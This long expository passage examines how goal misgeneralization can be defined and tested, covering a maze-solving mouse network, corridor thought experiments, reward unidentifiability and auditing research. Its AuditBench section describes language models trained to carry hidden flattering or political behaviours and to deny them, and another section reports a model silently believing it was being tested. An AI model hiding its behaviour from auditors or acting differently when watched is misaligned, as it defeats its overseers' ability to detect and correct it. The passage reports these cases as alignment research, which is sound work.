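*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed search for a goal inside a misgeneralizing network. It studies another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. The paper examines how the agent's 3.5-million-parameter network determines which way the mouse goes.

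Mini and colleagues first looked at behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese was correct 71.4 percent of the time. A statistical model using three distances, such as the distance from the split to the cheese, was correct 82.4 percent of the time, reducing errors by a little over a third. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues.

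The straight-line distance to the cheese predicted the mouse's choice even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps. This is hard to explain if the mouse only compares the lengths of the routes, because cheese just behind a wall is close in a straight line but may take many steps to reach. The researchers suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. This could be a goal that switches on in certain contexts, but it also resembles a reflex.

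They then looked inside the network. About halfway through, its activations form 128 grids, called channels, which roughly map the maze. In 11 channels, the strongest activity appeared where the cheese was. To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with ones recorded in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the split changed in 40 percent of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in only 11 percent. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choices mainly through the cheese's location, though the changes in the second case suggest that they also carry other information.

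Setting one of 32,768 activations to a large positive value often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze. The researchers scored these edits by the geometric mean of the probabilities the network gave to each step along the route to the chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647 and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also track it. The mouse sometimes ignored the edits, as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

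These experiments show that the representation affects behaviour, which the critic's estimates in CoinRun did not show. Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but the channels follow the cheese as it moves, just as Half-blind's stored cell follows the coin in the corridor. They may therefore record where the cheese is, rather than that the mouse wants it. In that case, editing them would give the mouse a false belief about the cheese's location.

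Another of their interventions fits this description. They recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference as the network ran. This made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but Mini and colleagues found that it often behaved as if it hadn't perceived the cheese. Adding the difference didn't make the mouse seek the cheese more. A similar vector for the top-right corner drew the mouse towards the corner when added, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. If each vector represented the strength of a goal, one would expect adding and subtracting it to have opposite effects. Better evidence of a goal would be an edit that stops the mouse seeking the cheese but leaves the network's record of the cheese's location intact.

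The mouse also doesn't fit easily into a definition that assumes each system has one mesa-objective. A single objective could reward reaching the cheese when it is near and reaching the corner otherwise, but nobody has found such an objective in the network. Under Ngo et al.'s definition, the mouse can have both goals, and its failure in a particular maze is goal misgeneralization if the corner goal outweighed the cheese goal there. Applying this definition still requires showing that the network predicts where its moves will lead, which these experiments didn't test.

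### Planting something to find

Nobody knows for certain what goal a naturally trained network has, so it is hard to tell whether a method for finding goals has worked. Researchers can instead train a model to have a hidden property and then ask investigators to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly arguing against AI regulation, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

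The team also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. Before that training, models taught the behaviour through sample conversations confessed on about 9 percent of test prompts, and models taught through synthetic documents confessed on about 51 percent. The more effective of two methods reduced these rates to about 1 and 2 percent, respectively. Training can therefore make a model's answers about itself go from fairly informative to nearly useless without removing the behaviour.

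The investigator was another language model, which questioned each target and then made as many as ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the behaviour about 37 percent of the time. The best tools raised this to more than 50 percent without looking inside the network. They used an additional model to write many varied prompts. This exposed the model that praised only Anthropic researchers, because in some of the prompts the user claimed to work at Anthropic.

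Tools that read or change a model's internal activity gave mixed results and helped mainly with easier targets. The best was the activation oracle, which Anthropic describes as a model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. For one group of models trained on synthetic documents, it raised the success rate on opposition to AI regulation from 0 to 88 percent. In other cases its answers were too general or noisy to help.

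Some of the failures were due to the investigator rather than the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output separately, and often found clear evidence of the hidden behaviour even when giving the investigator that tool hadn't helped. The investigator might try a good tool only five to ten times, follow a false lead, or see the right behaviour and dismiss it as incidental.

AuditBench is weaker evidence about goals than about behaviours, because the planted properties are behaviours. A model trained to flatter may have the goal of winning approval, or it may just have a habit of flattering, and an investigator who reports "it flatters users" succeeds either way. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour, and behaviours planted with synthetic documents were much easier to find. So it's hard to predict how well the same tools would find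 a goal that nobody had planted.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to translate internal activity directly into text. They used two copies of a language model. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstructions. On a benchmark for finding what is wrong with an intentionally misaligned model, automated investigators did better with this tool than without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

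Anthropic explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so descriptions can't be checked directly and are judged, as a substitute, by how well they allow reconstruction. In the corridor example, if the first copy always described Right-walker's stored 5 as "the coin is at 5", the second copy could learn to recover the activation perfectly, and a reader would mistake a goal for a belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly address this problem by checking their case studies with independent methods. In one, descriptions indicated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested when it hadn't said so. This case also concerns a belief, and beliefs about the immediate situation may be easier to verify than goals, because a researcher can change the situation and see whether the description changes with it.

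### How much of a network can anyone read?

Two leading research groups have scaled back their aim of explaining networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering during 2025 and now works on problems where it can measure practical progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had aimed to break models down into understandable components and explain how those components interact. That team now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

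Lindsey also argues that reading internal activity is becoming more urgent, because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. If that continues, investigators will learn less from a model's outputs and written reasoning, and will have to rely more on the internal evidence these definitions require.

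In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Many in the field had concluded that networks represent unrelated concepts in the same neuron, partly because a neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes much of the confusion to that network's design and to weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but with later design improvements and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them are.

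Even if Cammarata is right, understanding neurons one at a time would not be enough to identify a goal. The cheese channels are easy to read, since a map of their activity shows the cheese's position. But Mini and colleagues still had to replace and edit those activations to show that the network uses them, and even then the results were compatible with the channels only recording where the cheese is. Whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner in a given maze may depend on how later layers combine many such signals.

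## What stops every failure from counting as the pursuit of some goal?

Any definition of goal misgeneralization needs a rule for what counts as a goal, and if the rule is too loose, every failure qualifies as the pursuit of a goal. For example, every policy is optimal for a constant reward, such as 0 for every outcome, because no outcome is better than any other. If this reward counts as a goal, then when Breaker steps at random in the corridor test, it is perfectly pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend rather than breaking down.

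An observer can also define a goal to fit a single run. If Breaker happens to step right, left, right, right, left, a reward of 1 for exactly that sequence makes the run uniquely optimal.

### Trivial goals in a formal definition

Friedl and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization allows the constant reward, because "some other" utility can be 0 everywhere, and Breaker is optimal for that utility in the test. The formal version in the paper's appendix also allows it, since it requires the agent's policy to maximise expected utility on each distribution but places no condition on the utility.

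Conditions elsewhere in the paper would exclude a constant utility. One is domain dependence, which Friedl and colleagues assume for some of their theorems about honesty. A utility is domain dependent if two distributions have no optimal policy in common. A constant utility is not domain dependent, but neither is "end at 5", because walking right is optimal for that goal wherever the coin is. Adding domain dependence to the definition would therefore exclude Right-walker along with Breaker.

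Substantial divergence is a better candidate. It requires some distribution on which every optimal policy for the rival utility scores very badly on the training objective. The constant utility doesn't diverge, because Seeker is optimal for it and still gets the coin. But an observer can satisfy the requirement with a slightly less trivial goal, such as "end at 5, unless the coin is at −5, in which case anything will do". This goal diverges because every optimal policy for it misses the coin when the coin is at 3. When the coin is at −5, any behavior is optimal for the goal, including Breaker's.

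Requiring the divergence to occur in the test itself closes that gap. Breaker takes all 32 possible walks equally often, so it is optimal there only for goals that rank every walk equally, including the walk to the coin. But a breakdown need not be random. A hypothetical policy, Ditherer, always steps right, left, right, left, right in the test and so ends at cell 1. The goal "end at 1" diverges from the coin goal in the test, and Ditherer achieves it every time. The repaired definition would therefore count Ditherer as misgeneralizing, although Langosco and colleagues' comparison attributes the same five steps to a device when devices can see their position.

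Friedl and colleagues' impossibility lemma is unaffected because it covers only rival utilities that diverge from the training objective but share its optimal policies in training.

### Planners and rewards

The difficulty goes beyond constant rewards. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers how a machine might learn what people want by watching what they do. People make systematic mistakes, so their behaviour depends on both a reward function R and a planner p, which includes all their biases and turns R into a policy. A planner and a reward are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

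Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof is a single line: choose the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. An observer who knows what someone would do in every possible situation therefore still can't rule out any reward. Here are six ways to split Right-walker's behaviour:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about Right-walker |
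|---|---|---|
| Finds the best walk | 1 for ending at 5 | It wants the right-hand end |
| Finds the best walk, but assumes the coin is always at 5 | 1 for ending on the coin | It wants the coin and has a false belief |
| Finds the worst walk | −1 for ending at 5 | It wants to avoid the right-hand end and always fails |
| Walks right whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It wants nothing |
| Takes the step with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step right | It wants to do whatever it does |
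| Takes the step with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each step right | It wants to do the opposite of whatever it does |

All six produce the same steps wherever the coin is. The last three are versions of what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which exist for any policy.

A natural response is to choose the simplest split. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, because a program for the pair becomes a program for the policy once we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. In the other direction, a few extra lines turn any program for the policy into a degenerate pair. For the planner that ignores its reward, written p_π, this gives

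K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every compatible pair (p, R), where c is a small constant. The degenerate pair can simply contain the sensible one. If the shortest description of a chess program's behaviour is "search for moves that win", then the degenerate planner is "ignore the reward and do what a search for winning moves would do", which is hardly longer. The sensible pair also has an opposite, (−p, −R), which reverses both the planner and the reward. It costs only two changes of sign.

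The constant c depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the result to "reasonable" languages, in which these basic operations are short.

They also consider other measures of simplicity. A penalty on running time seems to count against the greedy planner in the fifth row, which has to run the policy once for every action it compares. But the planner that ignores its reward takes about as long as the policy, so the penalty doesn't count against it. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, fails because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost empty. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would still let an observer use one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

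Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible split of human behaviour is more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible split would have to specify the exact size of this bias for each product and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so any particular split contains information about whoever made it.

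This part of the argument applies less clearly to trained networks. Right-walker has no such biases, and "find the best walk to 5" is a short description. But the proven part is enough to create a problem, because if the sensible and degenerate splits are about equally simple, we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

### What more environments can reveal

Observers can try to learn a system's goal by testing it in more situations. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) worked out how much this helps if the agent always acts optimally. They distinguish two reasons why an observer can't identify the agent's reward. Representational unidentifiability arises because rescaling a reward, or adding the same amount to every state, never changes what the agent does. No experiment can remove it, but it is mostly harmless, since such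 rewards express the same preferences. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the agent's behavior so far fits two rewards that express different preferences, and testing the agent in more environments can resolve it.

In one example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may also value another square, y, and prefer shortest paths that pass through it. Adding walls to the grid settles whether it values y, because the agent then chooses y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

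Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely rearrange the environment needs few experiments. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. Then, in every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1. For d states and a precision of ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε). With eleven states and a precision of 0.01, the procedure would take about 15 experiments.

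Few experimenters have that much control, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only add walls to a 10-by-10 grid, where the most valuable square had a reward of 10. With a single maze, even the best of the many variants they tried had an error of more than 5 for some square. Choosing further mazes to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible effectively reduced the error.

None of these experiments can rule out the constant reward, because any behaviour is optimal for it. Amin and Singh classify it as a case of representational unidentifiability, but it isn't harmless here. They allow their method to return any answer when the true reward is constant, so it would treat each of Breaker's random choices as a preference and return a complete set of values.

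An agent's reward is even harder to identify without the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a third kind of unidentifiability, which arises when the observer doesn't know how well the agent plans. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily solve this, because for any reward there is some planner that reproduces the agent's behaviour in all of them.

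### Bounds on what a rational agent will do

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) rule out bad planning by assumption and ask how well an observer could then predict an agent's choices after a shift. They assume that the agent has an internal causal model of the world and picks the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of its actions in training. The observer sees the agent's actions, the circumstances in which it takes them and the resulting utility, but not the model.

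The running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40 percent of patients have a certain blood pressure, and among them A always works and B works half the time. The AI then moves to a population in which another drug sets everyone's blood pressure to that level. Nobody has seen how the other 60 percent of training patients would respond to either treatment at this blood pressure. Over the whole population, the AI may therefore believe that A works for anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of patients and B for anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. Its estimate of A's advantage can be anywhere from −40 to 80 percentage points. This range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

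The range gets narrower as the new situation becomes more common in training. If the success rates stayed the same but more than two thirds of the training patients had that blood pressure, the observer could be sure the AI wouldn't choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that their condition for ruling out an action is exact for shifts like this one, which fix the values of some variables. Whenever the condition fails, there are two possible internal models that fit all the training data but lead to different actions. If the AI knows only that some part of the environment has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any action.

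The coin is never at −5 in the corridor's original training, so we can't infer anything about the test from the bounds. A grounded, rational agent might walk left or right, depending on a part of its internal model that was never checked in training.

So far the observer has known what the agent wants, but Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent with a proxy goal. In the medical example, suppose a treatment that succeeds by the designers' measure has a probability of at least 0.9 of also succeeding by the AI's own measure. A's advantage over B is then at least −0.64, compared with −0.4 when the observer knew the goal. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the bound falls to −1, which gives no information. The observer can therefore use the method to bound the damage from a proxy goal they already know something about, but not to discover one.

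### Extra information and what it assumes

A commenter on *2-D Robustness* argued that Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out only the naive way of splitting behaviour into capabilities and objectives, because people always have further information.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few will be enough. Each way of ruling out trivial goals relies on some assumption of this kind, but it is unclear whether assumptions that work for judging people also work for trained networks.

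**A prior over goals.** Langosco and colleagues' definition has the observer give each candidate goal a weight in advance. Their gridworld check left trivial goals off the list. Suppose we add "no preference" as a third goal in the corridor, and an agent with that goal picks its steps at random. If the new goal gets a third of the weight, devices still explain Breaker better than agents do, by about 0.02 in average log-likelihood. If it gets half, agents explain Breaker better by about 0.03, and the random walker counts as misgeneralizing. A prior that favours simple goals makes this outcome more likely, since no goal is simpler than having no preference. This reply therefore assumes that the observer already knows which goals are plausible.

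To avoid goals that overfit a policy's behaviour, MacDermott and colleagues let the observer leave the agent's actions out of the variables that goals may refer to. This excludes a reward of 1 for each step right, and a constant reward scores 0 on their measure. The approach assumes that the observer has chosen the right variables. They warn that a system pursuing something nobody thought to measure may get a misleadingly low score.

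An observer can fit a goal to a system's behaviour in some situations and test whether it predicts behaviour in others, as Brown and Young did with pairs of objects. This works well against goals tailored to behaviour already observed. Suppose someone explains Right-walker by a reward for ending at 5 when the coin is at 5 or −5, and says nothing about other positions. That goal gives no prediction for a coin at 3, while plain "end at 5" correctly predicts that Right-walker will still end at 5. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't count against this test, because it concerns an observer who already knows the entire policy and has nothing left to predict. But the test assumes that the system keeps the same goal across situations, which the cheese-seeking mouse apparently doesn't. The observer also needs some idea of what the system believes, and training data may reveal little about that,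 as in the medical example.

The commenter suggested fine-tuning and prompting experiments. A prompt is another input, so the policy already includes the response to it, and the theorem covers it. Fine-tuning changes the network, so it provides evidence that isn't in any list of the original policy's actions. Interpreting that evidence requires assuming that a skill which returns quickly was there all along. Even then, the evidence is about capability, which Right-walker and Breaker may both have. Shah and colleagues still have to rely on the word "non-trivial" to say that only Right-walker is pursuing another goal.

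Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which examining an agent's algorithm would help identify its goal. Alice is playing poker and holds a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. If her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's confidence and calls when it is below one half, she wants to lose, perhaps to flatter him. Both algorithms produce the same action, but anyone who reads the code can tell them apart.

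This assumes that the variables mean what their names suggest. A trained network has no variable names, so an investigator has to establish what each internal quantity stands for, as with the cell number that Half-blind and Right-walker both store. Rajcic and Søgaard add that a goal may not be entirely inside the system. A mouse might learn to find cheese while representing only "something yellow", and whether its goal is cheese then depends partly on what else around it is yellow.

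Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that different systems may implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. With enough networks for a reliable result, the classifiers did no better than chance. This is good evidence against a general-purpose goal detector that reads raw weights, but weaker evidence against studying one network closely, as Mini and colleagues did.

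### Does the verdict depend on the observer?

All of these replies require somebody to choose a prior, a list, a set of test situations, a threshold, or an interpretation of a network's internal states. Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Drawing on Dennett, they argue that if successful prediction is what justifies attributing a goal, then several attributions can be equally valid, because each can predict equally well in its own context.

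They propose putting systems in realistic simulations with other agents and recording features such as persistence, without first deciding what the goal is. They concede that a simulation may soon be out of date because the way people use AI agents keeps changing. They would also accept measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, provided that researchers state the assumptions and use the measures only where appropriate.

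Ditherer shows both the strength and the limits of this objection. Suppose one observer applies MacDermott and colleagues' measure using only goals about the final cell. The best candidate is "end at 1", which 10 of the 32 possible walks achieve, so Ditherer scores ln 3.2, about 1.16 nats. If another observer allows goals about every cell on the walk, "stay on cells 0 and 1" predicts each step with certainty, and the score rises to the maximum of 3.47 nats. The same five steps therefore look weakly or perfectly goal-directed, depending on which goals the observer considers.

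These observers can still run another experiment by starting Ditherer at cell 4. A policy whose goal is to be on cells 0 and 1 will walk left, while one that is stuck in a loop will go back and forth between 4 and 5. Which way Ditherer walks doesn't depend on which goals the observers chose to consider.

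## Which definitions agree on the same cases, and which can be tested?

Researchers who disagree about Ditherer's goal can still agree on which way it walks from cell 4. They can run the same kind of experiment on a trained system, but the result may count as goal misgeneralization under one definition and not another. Six cases show where the definitions differ. Three are the corridor policies Right-walker, Half-blind and Breaker. The other three are trained systems: a CoinRun agent that runs toward the right-hand end but sometimes dies on the way, the skin-lesion classifier that responded to rulers, and an agent that collects more keys than it can use.

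### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues trained the key-collecting agent in mazes that contain keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by touching it. If it then reaches a chest, it uses up the key to open the chest and earns a reward. Keys earn nothing by themselves. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

In training, there are fewer keys than chests, so the agent needs every key to open as many chests as possible. In the test, there are more keys than chests, and half the keys are useless. The trained agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it also spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory, in a corner of the screen, while chests remained unopened.

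In CoinRun's training levels, reaching the right-hand end was a perfect proxy for getting the coin. Collecting keys is an imperfect proxy even in training, because an agent that gathered keys and never visited a chest would earn nothing. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because picking up a key happens more often than opening a chest. Their maze agent also relied on an imperfect proxy. When the cheese could be anywhere in a region in the upper right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

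It's harder to say how badly the key-collecting agent did. Its reward was much lower in the test than in training, but the two used different kinds of maze, and this comparison doesn't show how far the agent fell short of the best possible score. Delay alone reduces the reward only slightly, because Langosco and colleagues discounted rewards by 0.1 percent per step. A chest opened 100 steps late loses about 10 percent of its value, but the agent gets nothing for a chest it never opens because it is chasing the keys in its own inventory.

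### Where the verdicts split

In this table, "yes" means that the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. In Hubinger's terms, that is capability robustness without objective robustness.

| Case | Hubinger | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Friedl and colleagues | Preferences | Internal goals | Reason for the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-walker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
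| Half-blind | Depends | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | It wants the coin but can't see it |
| Breaker | No or unclear | No | No | Yes | Depends | No | Random steps are optimal for an agent that wants nothing |
| CoinRun agent that sometimes dies | Probably | Probably | Depends | No | Depends | Unknown | It plays imperfectly and may not recognise the coin |
| Keys-and-chests agent | Depends | Probably | Probably | No | Depends | Unknown | It still opens chests, and may either want keys or overestimate their use |
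| Ruler-detecting classifier | Depends | Not covered | Depends | No | Probably not | Unknown | Rulers influence its answers without determining them |

The six definitions all agree on only one case, Right-walker, and only if devices can see their position, 50 demonstrations count as quick tuning, and Right-walker chooses its steps by planning a route to a stored target.

Definitions based on what a policy does classify the half-blind case differently from those based on its goal or what it could learn to do. Under Hubinger's definition, the classification depends on whether the observer treats the policy's steps as mistakes.

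Breaker counts under Friedl and colleagues' definition only because they allow a utility that is the same for every outcome. The preference definition has a similar weakness. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes still has a complete and transitive ordering, and if it misses the coin because of this indifference, that ordering is the wrong one. To call Breaker's failure a breakdown, an observer has to say that its steps don't express any preference ordering, not even indifference.

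Langosco and colleagues classified the CoinRun agent's failures by outcome instead of applying their own formal definition. They recorded a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralization if it reached the end without the coin. They measured the capability failure rate on training levels and the goal misgeneralization rate on test levels, so one agent contributes to both. Classifying episodes this way is sensible for reporting results, but the formal definition classifies a policy by the average over its trajectories. The deaths might not change that average much, since an agent that dodges three enemies and dies at the fourth has still behaved purposefully for most of the episode.

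Friedl and colleagues' definition excludes all three trained systems because it requires optimal behaviour. In keys-and-chests, even a flawless key collector might fail this requirement, because collecting keys is an imperfect proxy for opening chests. It would sometimes delay opening a chest to fetch another key, which could keep it from reaching the best training score.

Under Hubinger's definition, how the key-collecting agent is classified depends on how much weight the observer infers that its goal gives to keys and to chests. If the goal values both, an agent that pursued it perfectly would open every chest it had time to open, and would do little harm as measured by the training reward. If the goal values only keys, the agent might not open any chests.

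How the preference definition classifies the agent depends on why the agent collects surplus keys. It may want keys for their own sake, or it may want chests and falsely believe that it will need every key, as it did in training. The agent made a mistake in the inventory episodes under either explanation, because it apparently mistook the picture of a key it already had for a key it could still collect.

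The ruler-detecting classifier also seems better described as having a false belief, because its output is a judgement about a lesion and it treats a ruler as evidence for that judgement. Shah and colleagues list another medical case, a system that was more likely to diagnose pneumonia in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients, and interpret its goal as detecting the hospital. But patients at those hospitals may well be more likely to have pneumonia, so the system could be relying too heavily on a real clue.

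No one knows whether any of the three trained systems has an internal goal. In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* concluded that the examples so far proved only behavioural goal misgeneralization. It also suggested that whether a system has an internal goal may not matter, because a capable system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned in practice, whatever its network represents.

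### What would refute a claim?

The definitions also differ in what evidence they need.

| Definition | What to measure | What to choose by hand | What would refute a claim of goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Behaviour in enough situations to infer a goal | Which actions are mistakes, and what counts as doing well | The agent does badly at the inferred goal, or perfect pursuit of that goal would do no harm by the training reward |
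| Langosco and colleagues | Test reward, and the likelihood of the trajectories under agents and under devices | Candidate goals, devices, prior weights, and what counts as low reward | Devices explain the behaviour at least as well as agents, or the reward is not low |
| Shah and colleagues | Test scores on the intended task and a rival task, and the cost of tuning compared with learning from scratch | The meanings of "quickly", "well" and "non-trivial" | Tuning costs about as much as learning from scratch, or the system does the rival task badly |
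| Friedl and colleagues | The distance from the best possible score, in training and in the test | The rival goal, and what counts as "very suboptimal" | The agent is not optimal for the intended goal in training, or for the rival goal in the test |
| Preferences | Choices between outcomes, and the system's beliefs about its options | Which outcomes to compare, and how finely to distinguish goals | The system chooses as intended once someone corrects its beliefs |
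| Internal goals | Which internal states affect its actions, and what changes those states | What counts as representing an outcome or planning | Editing the supposed goal changes nothing, or the supposed goal turns out to record a fact about the world |

Several of these refutations work only against a claim that names the rival goal. The definitions from Shah and colleagues and from Friedl and colleagues require only that *some* other goal fits, so when one candidate fails, a defender can propose another. Langosco and colleagues similarly wrote of their own experiments that showing a plausible proxy exists was enough for their purposes. But they also tested a specific rival, "get to the wall", and the permeable-wall experiment refuted it as an account of the policy.

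By contrast, once someone has named a rival, the claim in Friedl and colleagues' definition is too easy to refute. A single mistake in training is enough, so the test almost always gives the same answer for trained systems.

The failure condition also needs a numerical threshold. Marklund and colleagues point out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not low reward, and that Shah and colleagues don't formally specify a reference value. A researcher who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can make nearly any disappointing score count as a failure.

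### A test that a researcher could run

None of the definitions comes with a full experimental procedure, but one can combine the parts that are measurable:

1. Before the test, write down the intended goal, the distribution shift, the score that will count as failure, and the highest tuning cost that will count as quick.
2. List the rival goals, including "no preference" and simple habits.
3. Measure how well the system achieves each goal after the shift. Compare its scores with the best possible ones and with those of a system that ignores the goal.
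4. Tune the system on the intended task in the new setting, and train a fresh system on the same task for comparison.
5. Find new situations in which the remaining rivals predict different actions, record the predictions, and run the system there.

A claim of goal misgeneralization holds up if the system does badly at the intended goal and does clearly better at a rival goal than a system that ignores the rival goal would. The system must also learn the intended task quickly, and then act as we would expect if it were pursuing the rival goal, in situations that nobody used to choose that goal. The claim fails if any of these conditions is not met.

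The first step is to rule out the explanation that the designers rewarded the wrong thing. *Outer vs inner misalignment* sorts a policy's behaviour in a new environment into four kinds: incompetent, competent and desirable, and two kinds that are competent but undesirable. For those two, a high score on the original reward function indicates a misspecified reward, and a low score indicates goal misgeneralization. This requires applying the original reward function in the new environment, which is easy for coins and chests, but nobody could do it for InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting.

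### The invisible coin

The third step needs a system that ignores the goal, because an agent can achieve a goal by accident. In CoinRun, an agent running to the right-hand end will sometimes hit a coin in its way. Two teams estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible.

Langosco and colleagues calculated a base rate for a "fully misgeneralizing" policy, one that treats the coin as invisible. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than this. This suggests that the coin had some influence on them, even though the paper describes them as generally ignoring it completely. But the rate could also be lower because the agents died more often, since an episode counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent reaches the end of the level. Ruling this out would require comparing the number of coins collected as well as the number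 missed.

Shah and colleagues retrained the agent with a different learning algorithm and measured its average reward over 1,000 episodes for each range of coin positions. The agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin, so they attribute its successes to chance.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. "Nearly identical" allows for a small effect, and the teams differed in how they trained the agents, where they put the coins and what they measured. Both results are evidence against the claim that these agents were mainly trying to get the coin and often failing. Neither shows what the agents were doing instead, since hiding the coin would make no difference to an agent whose goal is the wall, one whose goal is to go right, or one that can't recognise a coin.

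It would also help to show that the method can detect an agent that does pursue the coin. Shah and colleagues trained a suitable agent with coins spread over the last 20 percent of the level, and it learned to collect coins placed anywhere. Its reward should fall sharply if the coin becomes invisible.

The same method would work on the other two trained systems. A researcher could remove the ruler from a photograph and see whether the classifier changes its diagnosis of the lesion. In keys-and-chests, the researcher could hide the surplus keys. If the agent then opens the chests sooner, the keys were distracting it.

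For some goals, a random policy is a good enough comparison. In Shah and colleagues' game with apples, shields and monsters, agents trained on long episodes picked up shields at about the same rate as a random agent once the monsters were gone, as agents no longer pursuing shields should. The agent trained on short episodes collected more, which is evidence that it was pursuing them.

### Two kinds of retraining

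The fourth step measures whether the system could do what its designers wanted. The retraining proposal in a comment on *2-D Robustness* instead measures the system's competence at whatever it is doing, by counting the training steps a new system needs to match it at the inferred goal. This was meant to make the measure depend less on human judgement.

| | System that gets the training | Task | A high count means |
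|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on *2-D Robustness* | A new one | The inferred goal | The original is skilled at what it does |
| Shah and colleagues | The original, compared with a new one | The intended goal | The original lacks the capability |

In the corridor, the commenter's count separates Right-walker from Ditherer, the policy that alternates right and left and ends at cell 1. A new system that starts out moving at random ends at cell 5 in 1 of every 32 episodes and at cell 1 in 10 of every 32. It will therefore start earning reward much sooner when the inferred goal is "end at 1", so matching Ditherer should take less training and indicates less skill. The count can't distinguish Right-walker from Half-blind, because both walk to cell 5 in the test and an observer would infer the same reward for both. Shah and colleagues' tuning test can distinguish them if it uses several coin positions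 on the left.

The commenter also considered a version without an inferred reward, in which the new system learns to copy the original's behaviour. In this version, it is less clear when the copy has become as competent as the original. The commenter suggested training another model to tell the two apart. The copy's training would presumably stop when that model could no longer do so.

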